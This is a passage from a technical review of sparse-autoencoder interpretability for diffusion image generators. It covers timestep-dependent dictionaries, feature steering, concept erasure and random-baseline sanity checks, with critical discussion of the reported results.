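| Style edits that succeeded | 69% | 93% | 78% |
| Average rise in CLIP similarity | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Perceptual change to the picture (0 = identical) | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Edits at the early denoising steps moved objects, but style edits at those steps rearranged the picture without giving it the intended style. Edits at the middle steps changed the style and kept the layout, while edits at the final steps altered only small textures. The object edits also differed in strength, at 4,000 for the early steps, 400 for the middle steps and 1,000 for the final steps. This difference probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because even at 400 the middle edits distorted the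 picture without moving the object.

The style results are less reliable. Any rise in similarity counted as a success, so an edit with a random effect would succeed about half the time. Tinaz and colleagues also chose the style elements from the dictionary for the halfway step and, for the other steps, used the elements with the most similar labels. The dictionary for the first step may have had no element for a cartoon look.

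Explained variance was highest at the first step in all three blocks, so the same number of active elements described later activations less well. This is consistent with the layer representing more as the image forms.

### Reusing one dictionary at every step

Separate dictionaries can't show whether a feature persists, because nothing links an element at one step to an element at another. Surkov and colleagues tested persistence by applying their one-step dictionaries, without further training, to four-step SDXL Turbo and to 20-step SDXL, the slower model Turbo is based on. Across 100 pictures, the explained variance stayed high throughout denoising, and the codes of neighbouring steps became very similar after the first few steps.

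Both findings have limits. These dictionaries allow 160 active elements per vector, which makes it easier to fit unfamiliar activations. Similarity between neighbouring steps is also weak evidence of similarity between distant ones. Two codes with a cosine of 0.95 are about 18 degrees apart, so after five such changes in the same direction, the first and last codes would be about 90 degrees apart.

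Lei and Yao (2026) ran a stricter test in *SharedSAE*. They trained one dictionary of 10,240 elements, with only 20 active, on all 50 steps of SDXL and the same four blocks that Surkov and colleagues had studied. It explained about 60% of the variance on average and 54.5% in the middle block. The dedicated dictionaries of Tinaz and colleagues explained 57% to 63% in the middle block of Stable Diffusion v1.4. The generators and dictionary sizes differ, but sharing a dictionary doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much.

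The elements in use still changed. Lei and Yao compared the five elements most associated with each concept at the first step with the five most associated with it later. In the composition block, the average overlap between the two sets fell from 0.746 to 0.485 during denoising. The concepts' activity also shifted from the composition block towards the middle and style blocks. With "train" and "horse", for example, elements in the composition block were active early and faded as elements in the style block grew stronger.

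The results of Tinaz and of Surkov are therefore compatible. A single list of directions can fit every step even though the active directions, and the effects of changing them, vary from step to step. When Surkov and colleagues limited their edits to five of the 25 steps at a time, elements of the style block started to take effect later than those of the composition block.

A direction can also lose its influence while keeping its meaning. In FLUX.1, *DifFRACT* traced what activates individual elements and found that the source shifts from the prompt to the image as denoising proceeds. Late in the process, the half-finished picture may already contain a dog in a particular place, and that picture is part of the network's input at every remaining step. Adding a "dog" direction elsewhere then has to compete with what is already in the picture.

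### Adjusting a dictionary to the noise level

A shared dictionary may fit better if its encoder receives the noise level. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, tried this on PixArt-α, a text-to-image transformer with 28 blocks, training one dictionary per block. Before encoding an activation vector x, they compute

x_mod = x · (1 + scale) + shift,

where scale and shift are vectors that depend only on the noise level. Their starting values come from the layers that PixArt itself uses to adapt to the noise level. In the earlier example, a shift of −10 at the first step and +10 at the last would remove the offset at both ends. The decoder has one fixed direction per element, so the noise level affects when an element becomes active but not which direction it adds. The training loss combines the squared error with a term for the angle between the vector and its reconstruction, a sparsity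 term, and a penalty on differences between neighbouring steps.

The gains over an ordinary TopK dictionary were small. In the better of two training set-ups, the squared error was the same for both dictionaries on the training data but fell by about a fifth on new data, from 0.0126 to 0.0102. The cosine between vectors and their reconstructions rose from 0.962 to 0.964. Huang and colleagues list a sparsity of 5% for dictionaries with 73,728 elements. If that is the share of elements active at once, each vector uses about 3,700 of them. The paper appears to give the layer's width as 4,608, so the code would be too dense for a good fit to provide much evidence about sparse features.

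The dictionary's activations changed abruptly at the step where contours appeared in the picture. This supports a coarse-to-fine account of generation, and the evidence is stronger because the loss penalises differences between neighbouring steps and so discourages abrupt changes.

Giving a dictionary the noise level helps more with some activations than others. For the text tokens of FLUX.1, *DifFRACT* found that transcoders without the noise level had twice the error or needed several times as many active elements. In Lei and Yao's dictionary, removing the noise level only slightly reduced the overlap between the elements that represented a concept at different stages, from 0.735 to 0.720.

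### A dictionary of changes

Much of what a layer holds at one step is predictable from the step before. Yeung and colleagues use this to build dictionaries whose elements show when a feature enters. They record the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six points, ten steps apart, and normalise the activations. For each image position and each transition, they fit a linear prediction of the activation aᵢ from the previous one and keep the part that it misses:

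rᵢ = aᵢ − (Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ).

The dictionary's input is the first activation followed by the five residuals, (a₀, r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄, r₅). One code therefore describes the whole run at one image position.

Suppose a feature enters at the second recorded point with strength 3, and the layer keeps 90% of it at each later point. Its strengths are 0, 3, 2.7, 2.43, 2.19 and 1.97. With a prediction of 0.9 times the previous value, the residuals are 0, 3, 0, 0, 0 and 0. An element for this feature needs only one nonzero entry, which marks when the feature entered. To get its direction at every point, Yeung and colleagues run the prediction forwards:

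φ₀ = v₀, φᵢ = Wᵢφᵢ₋₁ + uᵢ,

where v₀ is the element's part for the first activation and uᵢ its part for the residual at point i.

They tested whether the codes record timing by changing the prompt at one of four known points during generation, for instance from a cat to a tiger. They then used a simple classifier to predict the point from the change in the code. The table compares four designs with 48 to 60 active elements per run at one image position.

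| Dictionary | Explained variance of activations | Explained variance of residuals | Correct timing of the prompt change (chance: 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for the whole run, with residuals | 47% | 31% | 45% |
| One for the whole run, without residuals | 58% | 18% | 31% |
| One per point, with residuals | 44% | 33% | 63% |
| One shared by all points | 53% | 20% | 35% |

Training on residuals fits the activations less well but captures the changes between points better. Separate dictionaries were best at timing because each of their elements belongs to one point, so the active elements already identify the time. But they can't be used to track a feature from one point to the next.

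With residuals, 64% of the elements concentrated at least three-fifths of their change on a single transition, compared with 4% without them. This measure favours the residual version because it uses the same linear prediction as the training. When Yeung and colleagues used plain differences between points instead, the advantage remained but was smaller, at 59% with residuals and 37% without.

Yeung and colleagues also compared their residual method with a TIDE-style dictionary on the largest transformer of Peebles and Xie, switching the category label at one of three points. The two dictionaries reconstructed activations about equally well. A classifier identified the switch point 80% of the time using the residual method and 51% using the TIDE-style dictionary, where chance is 33%. With only the five most informative elements, its accuracy was 62% and 54%, and that gap closed when the classifier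 couldn't use the size of the change. They trained one dictionary per design and studied one layer of each generator, so it isn't clear how much the results would vary across training runs or layers.

### Counting features that exist at different times

In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, features that never occur together end up in opposite directions. Features of a diffusion model that occur at different steps could share exactly the same direction. Later layers could not distinguish them by direction alone, but they also receive the noise level. For example, a transformer block that rescales its input according to the noise level can multiply a coordinate by zero at early steps and by one at late steps.

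Suppose a layer of width 2 uses (1, 0) for "object on the left" and (0, 1) for "object at the top" at early steps, then uses the same two directions for fur and grass at late steps. Over the whole run, four features share two dimensions. At any one step there are only two features, at right angles, so they don't interfere even if both are always active. The layer can represent more features than its width this way without sparsity, so a total above the width is not evidence for the mechanism in the toy model. Over 50 steps, a layer of width 1,280 could represent up to 64,000 features in this way. The success of shared dictionaries suggests that far too many directions in real generators keep the same meaning across steps for the total to come near that limit, but it doesn't rule out that some directions change meaning.

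A test for superposition therefore has to count the features present at one noise level and compare that number with the width. The dictionaries in this section don't supply that number directly:

- Separate dictionaries count a lasting feature once per step. Those of Tinaz and colleagues have 12 elements per dimension if you add up the three steps for one block, but only 4 at any single step.
- A shared dictionary may give two features that use the same direction at different times a single element, which would look polysemantic. It may also spend several elements on one feature whose direction turns gradually during denoising.
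- The residual dictionary has 3,840 elements, which is three times the width of the layer but only half of the 7,680 numbers it reconstructs.

Sorting the strongest examples of each shared element by denoising step would help separate these cases. An element that marks layout at early steps and texture at late ones would probably be two features that share one direction at different steps.

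## What happens when a feature is switched on or off during generation

To test whether an image generator uses a dictionary element, researchers steer along the element's direction, as they do with language models. They compare the result with an unsteered image made from the same prompt and starting noise. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites work on language models in which steering had different effects on different inputs, sometimes the opposite of the intended one.

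### Adding a direction inside a mask

Surkov and colleagues change what a transformer block adds at each image position:

Δ′ = Δ + α · M · f.

Here Δ is the block's original update at that position and f is the element's direction. M is 1 inside the area being edited and 0 elsewhere, and α sets the strength. A positive α adds the feature and a negative α subtracts it. If the area changes as expected from the element's label, the later layers must respond to this direction.

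The edit also changes the reading for any feature whose direction overlaps with f, just as plain sky produced a false reading for fur in the layer of width 2.

Classifier-free guidance complicates the edit because it runs the network twice per step, with and without the prompt, and amplifies the difference between the two predictions. If Surkov and colleagues added the direction on both runs, shifting each prediction by d, the shift would cancel out of that difference and the final prediction would move by only d. They therefore add the direction on the run with the prompt and subtract it on the other. If the network responded linearly, this would move the final prediction by (2s − 1)d, or 9d at a guidance strength s of 5.

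### Moving elements from one picture to another

Surkov and colleagues built the benchmark RIEBench to measure the effects of switching features on or off. They generate two pictures with SDXL Turbo from the same noise and two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a cute pig and a cute bunny. A segmentation model outlines the animal in each picture. Inside the outlines, they subtract the features most typical of the first picture and add those most typical of the second.

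The benchmark has nine kinds of edit: changing, adding or deleting an object, and changing content, pose, colour, material, background or style. The team checked the first 50 examples of each kind by hand and kept 296 in which both pictures showed the right content and the outlines fitted. They scored each edit by its CLIP similarity to the second prompt and by LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look. A good edit raises the similarity while changing the picture's appearance little.

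One comparison moved neurons, of which each block has 51,200, and the other moved the block's whole update inside the outline, without a dictionary. Dictionary elements did better than both for every kind of edit except deleting an object, where the object often moved to another part of the picture instead.

However, moving the raw updates was also highly effective. As the team moved more elements, the result approached that of the raw transfer, as expected, because the elements add up to the update apart from the reconstruction error. The dictionary has the advantage of splitting the update into parts that can be moved separately. Edits to these parts are good evidence that later layers respond to them, but the raw transfer also worked, so an edit can succeed without any assumption about how many features the layer holds.

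Most of the selected elements came from the detail block for edits to objects, content and pose, and from the style block for edits to colour, material, background and style. The composition block contributed few, although it had strong effects when the team edited pictures by hand. The ranking used activation strength, so these counts don't measure how much each block influences the picture.

### Finding one direction from a text query

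RIEBench requires a second picture that already shows the desired result. Xu and colleagues instead used a text query, such as "red dress", to choose a single element. For each element, they took the 64 image patches that activated it most strongly, each from a different picture. They averaged the patches' embeddings from SigLIP 2, a network that, like CLIP, represents pictures and text in the same space. The element whose average best matches the query provides the direction. Because "red dress" might retrieve an element for dresses in general, they also tried subtracting the embedding of "dress" from that of the full query, which gave better results for all 15 dictionaries on all three generators.

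The method was tested on 100 target properties in ten contexts each, for a total of 1,000 cases. Some prompts did not specify the property, and others asked for a conflicting one, such as a different colour. The chosen direction was applied to every masked token at every denoising step. The gain is the increase in SigLIP 2 similarity between the masked region and the query.

The table compares the best dictionary with two methods that have more information. The first generates the target picture from a rewritten prompt and uses the difference in activations between the two runs as its direction. The second returns the picture from the rewritten prompt. Brackets show the visual change outside the mask, and all values are multiplied by 1,000.

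| Generator | One dictionary element | Difference between activations | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 33.4 (166) | 38.8 (147) | 37.9 (393) |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 22.6 (about 55) | 29.0 (60) | 36.4 (290) |
| SANA, the multi-step teacher of SANA-Sprint | 30.0 (242) | 34.8 (219) | 39.3 (421) |

The best single element reached 86%, 78% and 86% of the gain from the activation difference, and the averages over all dictionaries were 79%, 69% and 82%. Xu and colleagues trained the SANA dictionaries only on SANA-Sprint, so those directions also worked in a related model.

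These figures are probably somewhat too high. For each case, the team kept the steering strength that gave the highest gain. SigLIP 2 also both selected the element and scored the result, so an element that happens to suit a quirk of SigLIP 2 would score well. The full results don't include a random direction, which would show how much gain comes from trying several strengths. Still, the two ways of choosing an element gave average gains of 30.6 and 21.8 on SANA-Sprint, and this large difference shows that the choice of direction matters.

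### Removing a concept

Steering can also remove unwanted content, such as nudity or a living artist's style, without retraining the generator. For *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) trained dictionaries on two cross-attention blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.5, one for styles and one for objects, using activations from all 50 denoising steps. They scored each element by its share of the total activation on pictures with the concept, minus its share on pictures without it, so high-scoring elements respond mainly to the concept. Removing an object required only about two elements.

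Where such an element has an above-average activation z, they replace it with

z′ = γ · μ · z,

where μ is the element's average activation on pictures with the concept and γ is a negative number. If z = 2, μ = 2 and γ = −1, then z′ = −4. Setting the element to zero would subtract 2 units of its direction from the activation vector, but this subtracts 6. The result is also a value the encoder never produces, because its activations can't be negative.

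The method was tested on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 objects, 50 styles and a version of Stable Diffusion trained to draw them. Classifiers measure how often the removed concept is absent, how often other concepts of the same type still appear, and how often concepts of the other type still appear. The three scores averaged 97.85% for styles and 83.69% for objects.

Suppressing elements of Lei and Yao's dictionary also had strong effects. They regenerated 139 pictures in which a detector had found nudity, this time with the relevant elements suppressed. The detector flagged only one of the new pictures, because of a visible foot. Styles were harder to remove. Suppressing 50 elements per block instead of 10 weakened a style further but did not fully remove it.

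Other evidence suggests that a generator's information about an object isn't confined to a few elements. Cywiński and Deja found that randomly chosen elements also identified the object far better than chance, so the information was spread over many elements. They reported that their removal held up well against an attack that adds optimised words to the prompt to bring the concept back. But in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026), the same attack on objects cut the removal rate from 83.7% to 34.2%, so the generator could evidently still draw most of the objects when given the added words.

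### Detecting works better than suppressing

Cassano and colleagues found that weak suppression left the object in the image, while strong suppression damaged the image. If one element held the whole concept, setting it to zero should remove the object. The need for large negative values suggests that other elements, neighbouring positions or the reconstruction error also hold part of the concept.

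After suppression at a typical strength for each method, between 19% and 84% of the activation values fell outside the original distribution, depending on the dictionary. The later layers had never received such inputs in training. The activation vectors were also often much longer than normal. A vision-language model found visible artifacts in 43% to 61% of the edited pictures, compared with 1% to 2% of unedited ones.

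Their alternative uses the dictionary only to find the object. It marks every position where one of the object's elements has an above-average activation, along with the immediate neighbours. It then replaces the activation vector at each marked position with one from a random unmarked position in the same picture. The generator itself therefore produced every vector in the result.

The table compares the two approaches on object removal, using the same dictionaries for both. *SAEmnesia* trains the dictionary with labels so that each concept has its own element, and the guided autoencoder also uses labels.

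| Dictionary | Average score, suppression | Average score, replacement | Artifacts, suppression | Artifacts, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cywiński and Deja | 82.29% | 84.35% | 57.0% | 16.3% |
| *SAEmnesia* (2025) | 91.51% | 93.45% | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| Guided autoencoder | 89.94% | 95.33% | 43.1% | 22.5% |

The best score, 95.33%, is 3.82 points above the previous best for a dictionary-based method. Scores for the same method can vary by more than that between papers. The average object score for the method of Cywiński and Deja is 83.69% in their own paper, 82.29% in this one and about 90% in a third. The reduction in artifacts is much larger, and human judges confirmed it. In the 927 comparisons where a judge preferred one picture, they chose replacement over suppression with the *SAEmnesia* dictionary 95.5% of the time.

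Replacement removes objects more reliably when it includes neighbouring positions. With the dictionary of Cywiński and Deja, it removed the object 85% of the time with the immediate neighbours and 49% of the time without them. Information about an object thus extends beyond the positions where its dictionary elements are strongly active.

Each approach removed the object only about 14% of the time on SDXL Turbo. Cassano and colleagues used the block that Surkov and colleagues had identified as the style block, so most of the information about objects may have been elsewhere.

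Work on video generators suggests that features can detect a concept without being good at suppressing it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EraseSAE*, trained a dictionary on HunyuanVideo with one part for the background and another for the concepts to be removed. Their detector measured a nudity rate of 68% without intervention and 51% after they subtracted the concept's elements. Using the same elements as a mask, and steering the generator towards a safe prompt only inside that mask, lowered the rate to 7%.

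These results support using the dictionary as a detector, but they are weaker evidence about its directions. Replacing a vector changes every feature at that position, so a successful removal shows only that the element marked the right place, not that the generator uses its direction. The failures of suppression don't show that the generator doesn't use the direction, because activations far outside the normal range could disrupt the network whatever their direction. Setting a naturally active element to zero, as Bricken and colleagues did with the Arabic element, is a fairer test of a direction. In the AxBench comparison, dictionaries also steered language models worse than simple baselines did.

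### Training elements to be more separate

Suppressing a feature can also damage concepts that should be kept. In the dictionary of Lei and Yao, one element was strongly active on the bodies of horses, cats and dogs, so suppressing it to remove horses could also affect cats and dogs. Kim, Jung and colleagues attribute much of this damage to elements shared between concepts, and propose a different way to train the dictionary.

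*Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the training loss that uses labels to pull together the codes of pictures showing the same concept and push apart the codes of different concepts. Cross-attention scores give more weight to the positions that match the concept's words. The paper also adds a second encoder layer, because one layer did not separate the codes clearly enough. The method still uses negative multipliers to suppress elements.

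After this training, the elements selected for one object never overlapped with those selected for another. The average score on object removal was about 95%, close to the best result for patch replacement. The advantage was greater when the method had to remove one combination, such as dogs in a cartoon style, and keep dogs in other styles and other objects in that style. It scored 94.52% on this task, compared with 65.72% for the best of the other methods and 56.93% for Cywiński and Deja's method.

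Kim and colleagues think patch replacement solves a different problem, since it addresses the abnormal activations and their method addresses the sharing. Their scores show that better-separated elements allow more selective edits. But they don't measure artifacts in the edited pictures, so they don't show whether the damage Cassano and colleagues found is gone.

The loss rewards separate codes, and a flexible encoder can assign different elements to dogs and cats even if the generator represents both with the same features. The zero overlap therefore doesn't show that the generator separates them. The method needs labels and produces elements that match them, so it is better suited to control than to finding out which features the network has.

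### Tracing how one element affects another

All these experiments show how changing an element affects the finished picture, but not how the effect passes through the model. *DifFRACT* traces part of that path in FLUX.1 Schnell. In 16 of the blocks that process text and image tokens separately, it replaces the MLPs with transcoders, one per token type in each block.

For one prompt and one denoising step, the team picks a target element and fixes the attention weights and normalisation scales at their values from that run. The input to the target element is then a constant plus a sum of contributions from earlier elements, the transcoders' errors, and the original text and image tokens. Each earlier element contributes its activation times a weight, which measures how well its direction, after passing through the layers between them, lines up with the target's input direction. An element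 with activation 3 and weight 0.5 contributes 1.5, and one with activation 2 and weight −0.4 contributes −0.8. Repeating this for the main contributors gives a graph of which elements influence which.

The team tested the graphs by multiplying selected activations by a factor, often a large negative one. People then labeled the pictures without knowing which edit had produced them. For a baseball bat, the graph included elements for the words "baseball bat" and others for related words such as "glove" and "hand". Suppressing the related elements left the shape of the bat but removed its identity in 87.5% of pictures, compared with 27.1% for suppressing the bat elements. The related elements aren't active on the words "baseball bat", so choosing elements by their activation on those words would miss them.

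Another graph contained an element that is active on the word "dog" and reduces the activation of cat elements. Reversing this element alone never turned a dog into a cat. Suppressing only the dog elements did so in 1 of 36 pictures, and making both edits did so in 13 of 36. The combined edit used different strengths from the separate ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the role of the element that reduces cat activation.

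The strictest test involved objects in unusual colours, such as a white stop sign, which the model often makes red. The team suppressed an element for red together with three others and compared several ways of choosing those three. Each row covers 240 pictures.

| Suppressed elements | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red and the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
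| Red and the three most often active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red and three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph produced the right colour more often than the fourth row, though the difference was not statistically significant, and the graph destroyed fewer objects. For a blue strawberry, however, it lost the strawberry in all 30 pictures.

The effect of an intervention also depends on the step when it is made. In experiments by Tinaz and colleagues, suppressing the text elements for a cat during the first two of four steps removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures, while suppressing them during the last two never removed it.

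The graphs are incomplete, especially for image tokens, where dictionary elements account for 46% of the target's input and errors account for 30%. The team examined about 2,000 elements and built about 150 graphs to find cases that suggested a testable explanation, so the published cases are not a random sample. Within those limits, the experiments are among the best evidence that a generator uses dictionary elements, because the graph predicts specific effects before the edit.

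### Steering and the number of features

Steering doesn't show how many other features share the layer, so even a successful edit is compatible with a layer that has no superposition.

The benchmarks are also too small to test whether a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Xu and colleagues tried 100 target properties in layers of width 1,152. UnlearnCanvas has 20 objects and 50 styles, and the layers that Cywiński and Deja used have 1,280 dimensions. Even if each of the 1,000 object-style combinations had its own perpendicular direction, they would all fit.

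To demonstrate superposition, an experiment would have to test more directions than there are dimensions, and also show that the effects can't be explained as mixtures of fewer features, as the extra curve detectors in InceptionV1 can.

Superposition predicts that adding one feature should slightly disturb unrelated features whose directions overlap with it. Most side effects in the removal experiments are of a different kind. An element shared by horses, cats and dogs may represent a four-legged body, a single feature common to all three. When Lei and Yao removed a green truck, the green stayed and spread into the background, which suggests that the colour and the object had partly separate directions. Neither result requires a model to represent more features than it has dimensions.

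Interference from a single element would be hard to see among these larger effects. Lei and Yao's dictionary has 10,240 elements, but its effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the directions spread over evenly, is 433. Random directions would score above 1,100. This rank implies a typical cosine between two elements of about 0.05 or slightly more, so adding 10 units of one would change the reading of an unrelated one by roughly 0.5. The effective rank can't exceed the layer's width of 1,280, however many features there are. It shows that the directions are crowded, but they could represent thousands of separate features or many versions of a few hundred.

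## Sparse fits that arise without superposition

Superposition predicts that a large dictionary will fit a layer with few active elements, many of which will make sense to people. Other conditions lead to the same result, including some in which the layer has no more features than dimensions. Researchers have built controls for language models that distinguish some of these cases, and the results give less reason to trust the usual scores.

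### Four rival explanations

The sparse structure may come from the images. If each patch of a photograph is a sum of a few strokes from a long list, then x = Dz, where the columns of D are the strokes and z holds their strengths. A layer that multiplies x by a matrix W produces Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions of the strokes but leaves z the same for any W. A dictionary could therefore recover strokes from an untrained network. Olshausen and Field worked directly on pixels and showed that photographs do have such a sparse description.

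A sparse dictionary can also fit well because most of the variance lies in a few directions. For example, a layer of width 1,152 might contain only Gaussian noise, with a variance of 10 along each of ten directions and 0.005 along each of the others. Twenty dictionary elements, one for each end of the ten strong directions, explain about 95% of the variance with ten active at a time. Ten active elements look sparse relative to a width of 1,152, but every vector uses all ten strong directions. Activations in FLUX.1, where ordinary dictionary training left fewer than 1,000 elements alive, have a similar imbalance.

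A sparse dictionary can split one continuous quantity into what look like many separate features. For example, a layer can store hue as a point on a circle, which takes two dimensions. Twelve dictionary elements spaced 30 degrees apart, with one active at a time, explain 97.7% of the variance, and a person could name each one (orange, yellow, teal and so on). The dictionary has six elements per dimension, even though the layer holds only one two-dimensional feature. Mixtures of archetypes can produce the same pattern.

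The simplest alternative to superposition is a rotated basis, as in the example of fur and wheels. Suppose a layer of width 4 stores four rarely active features along the perpendicular directions (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). Every neuron responds to all four features, so the neurons look highly polysemantic. A dictionary of four elements recovers each feature exactly, and a dictionary of sixteen could use its spare elements for common combinations. A dictionary can therefore separate features much better than the neurons do, even in a layer without superposition.

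### Dictionaries with random parts

If a dictionary's scores come from directions it has learned, a dictionary with random directions should score much worse. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They trained ordinary sparse autoencoders and three restricted versions:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions that rebuild the activation stay random, and only the encoder learns.
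- With a frozen encoder, the directions that decide when an element becomes active stay random. The thresholds and the decoder learn.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or more.

The table shows results for BatchTopK dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma, with 73,728 elements and 160 active at a time. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the element most related to a concept. The editing score measures whether swapping elements can, for example, make the model output that Paris is in Japan while it still outputs that Parisians speak French.

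| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing (chance: 0.50) | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automated interpretability scores were 0.90 for the trained dictionary and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing these tests doesn't guarantee that a dictionary has found meaningful features, and they stress that they are criticizing the tests rather than rejecting sparse autoencoders.

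Their summary that the restricted versions "match" trained dictionaries is too strong. The trained dictionaries were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. The soft-frozen version, which came closest, isn't really random, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 along any perpendicular direction, including that of a real feature. At Gemma's width of 2,304, the random part overlaps with other directions by only about 0.02, so it does little harm. The fully frozen versions are a cleaner test, and they lose a third or more of the explained variance.

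They do surprisingly well on probing, however, because among tens of thousands of elements, some will track almost any concept by chance. The frozen decoder also explained more variance when its random directions followed the spread of the real activations (0.57) than when they were drawn uniformly (0.43), so part of the fit comes from matching that spread.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether dictionaries that fit well recover the right directions, using artificial vectors of width 100 built from 3,200 known features with about 20 active. They tested four newer designs, whereas Plascencia's similar experiment used only an L1 penalty. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three designs almost none. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43%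 of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. The √(k/m) rule gives a typical interference of 0.45 for this setup, which made the test harder than most.

Their one comparison on images was less formal. They compared the dictionaries that Joseph and colleagues had trained on CLIP with untrained copies that had random weights. For rarely active elements in four layers, they looked at images that activated each element strongly, moderately and weakly. Some trained elements in layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. They did not score the elements, so this is only a hint that trained dictionaries for images have a smaller advantage than hand-picked examples suggest. Klotz and colleagues use a more careful version of the same control by subtracting an untrained dictionary's score.

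### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the network instead of the dictionary. They replaced the weights of Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers with the same mean and variance. They then trained TopK dictionaries on the activations, with 64 elements per dimension and 32 active at a time. They scored a sample of the elements with automated descriptions, much as Cunningham and colleagues had.

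For the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. In the smallest models the random networks scored lower, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues, who could tell trained one-layer models from random ones. When Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave each word a fresh random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to near chance. The descriptions therefore depended on structure in the text, and random weights preserve that structure.

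In random networks, however, the dictionary elements tended to respond to only one word or a few, at every depth. In trained networks, the later layers had elements that responded to many different words, as elements representing abstract concepts should. Heap and colleagues say their result doesn't rule out that dictionaries find more in trained models than in random ones. They also cite work on chess-playing models, where dictionaries extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

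Random layers may create sparsity as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues passed artificial sparse data and Gaussian noise through a small random network. Before the network, dictionaries could describe the sparse data with much less activity than the noise. Afterwards the difference was small, because the noise had also become easier to describe sparsely. A sparse fit in a deep layer may therefore be partly a product of the architecture.

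The opposite control keeps the trained network and removes structure from the input. *From Noise to Narrative* (2025) trained a dictionary for each layer of a CLIP model on 1.3 million images of pure random noise. Any concepts in these dictionaries must come from the network's weights, since the images contain none.

### Training the same dictionary twice

A third control keeps the network and data fixed and changes only the dictionary's random initialization, which is set by the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 elements on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. They paired the elements by similarity and counted a pair as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of elements were shared, and only 30%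 for dictionaries of 131,000 elements trained on Llama 3 8B.

The share of elements found in only one dictionary fell slowly as more runs were added. With nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the elements in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Many of these still had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its closest counterpart in the second run had a cosine of 0.10. Agreement between runs was higher with an L1 penalty than with TopK, rose with longer training, and fell with larger dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activation space, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

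Two dictionaries can disagree without either being wrong, as the hue circle shows. With two elements active at a time, three directions 120 degrees apart describe every hue exactly. A second run could find those directions turned by 60 degrees, which would work equally well. The best cosine between elements of the two runs would be 0.5, so none would count as shared.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence for this kind of ambiguity. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each element reappeared across runs. Many reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none; the average rate was about 75%. This figure isn't directly comparable to Paulo and Belrose's, because the dictionaries were smaller and only decoder directions were compared. Removing unstable elements damaged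 the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many unstable ones were removed. The unstable elements also lay in a smaller part of the activation space, which was much the same from run to run.

Some of the instability may come from the autoencoder itself. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces the single-pass encoder with a search for the best sparse code for each vector, much as Olshausen and Field did. Its dictionaries were more consistent across seeds on several vision and language models.

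In vision, Fel and colleagues had already found that dictionaries for DINOv2 differ between runs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether removing an element from one dictionary affects DINOv2's output in the same way as removing its counterpart from another. The share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

Dictionaries trained from different seeds can agree even when there is no discrete list of features to find. If two runs each cover the hue circle with twelve evenly spaced elements, every element in one run lies within 15 degrees of an element in the other, so the two have a cosine similarity of at least 0.96. All twelve would count as shared, although the circle has no natural division into twelve.

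### How reliable the benchmarks are

The benchmark scores behind these comparisons can be unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six evaluations in SAEBench, the standard test suite for language-model dictionaries, and ran each one five times on the same dictionary to measure how much its scores vary by chance. For the best-element probing score, two single runs have to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. The gap between the trained dictionary and the frozen decoder in the table above, on the same layer of the same model, is only 0.03.

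Two evaluations that switch off dictionary elements and measure the effect on classifiers failed more seriously. One checks whether this removes a misleading correlation, and the other whether it damages only the intended classifier. With 500 elements switched off, both scores fell as the dictionaries trained for longer, as though an untrained dictionary were better. The most reliable evaluation was a probing test that uses 113 datasets instead of 5.

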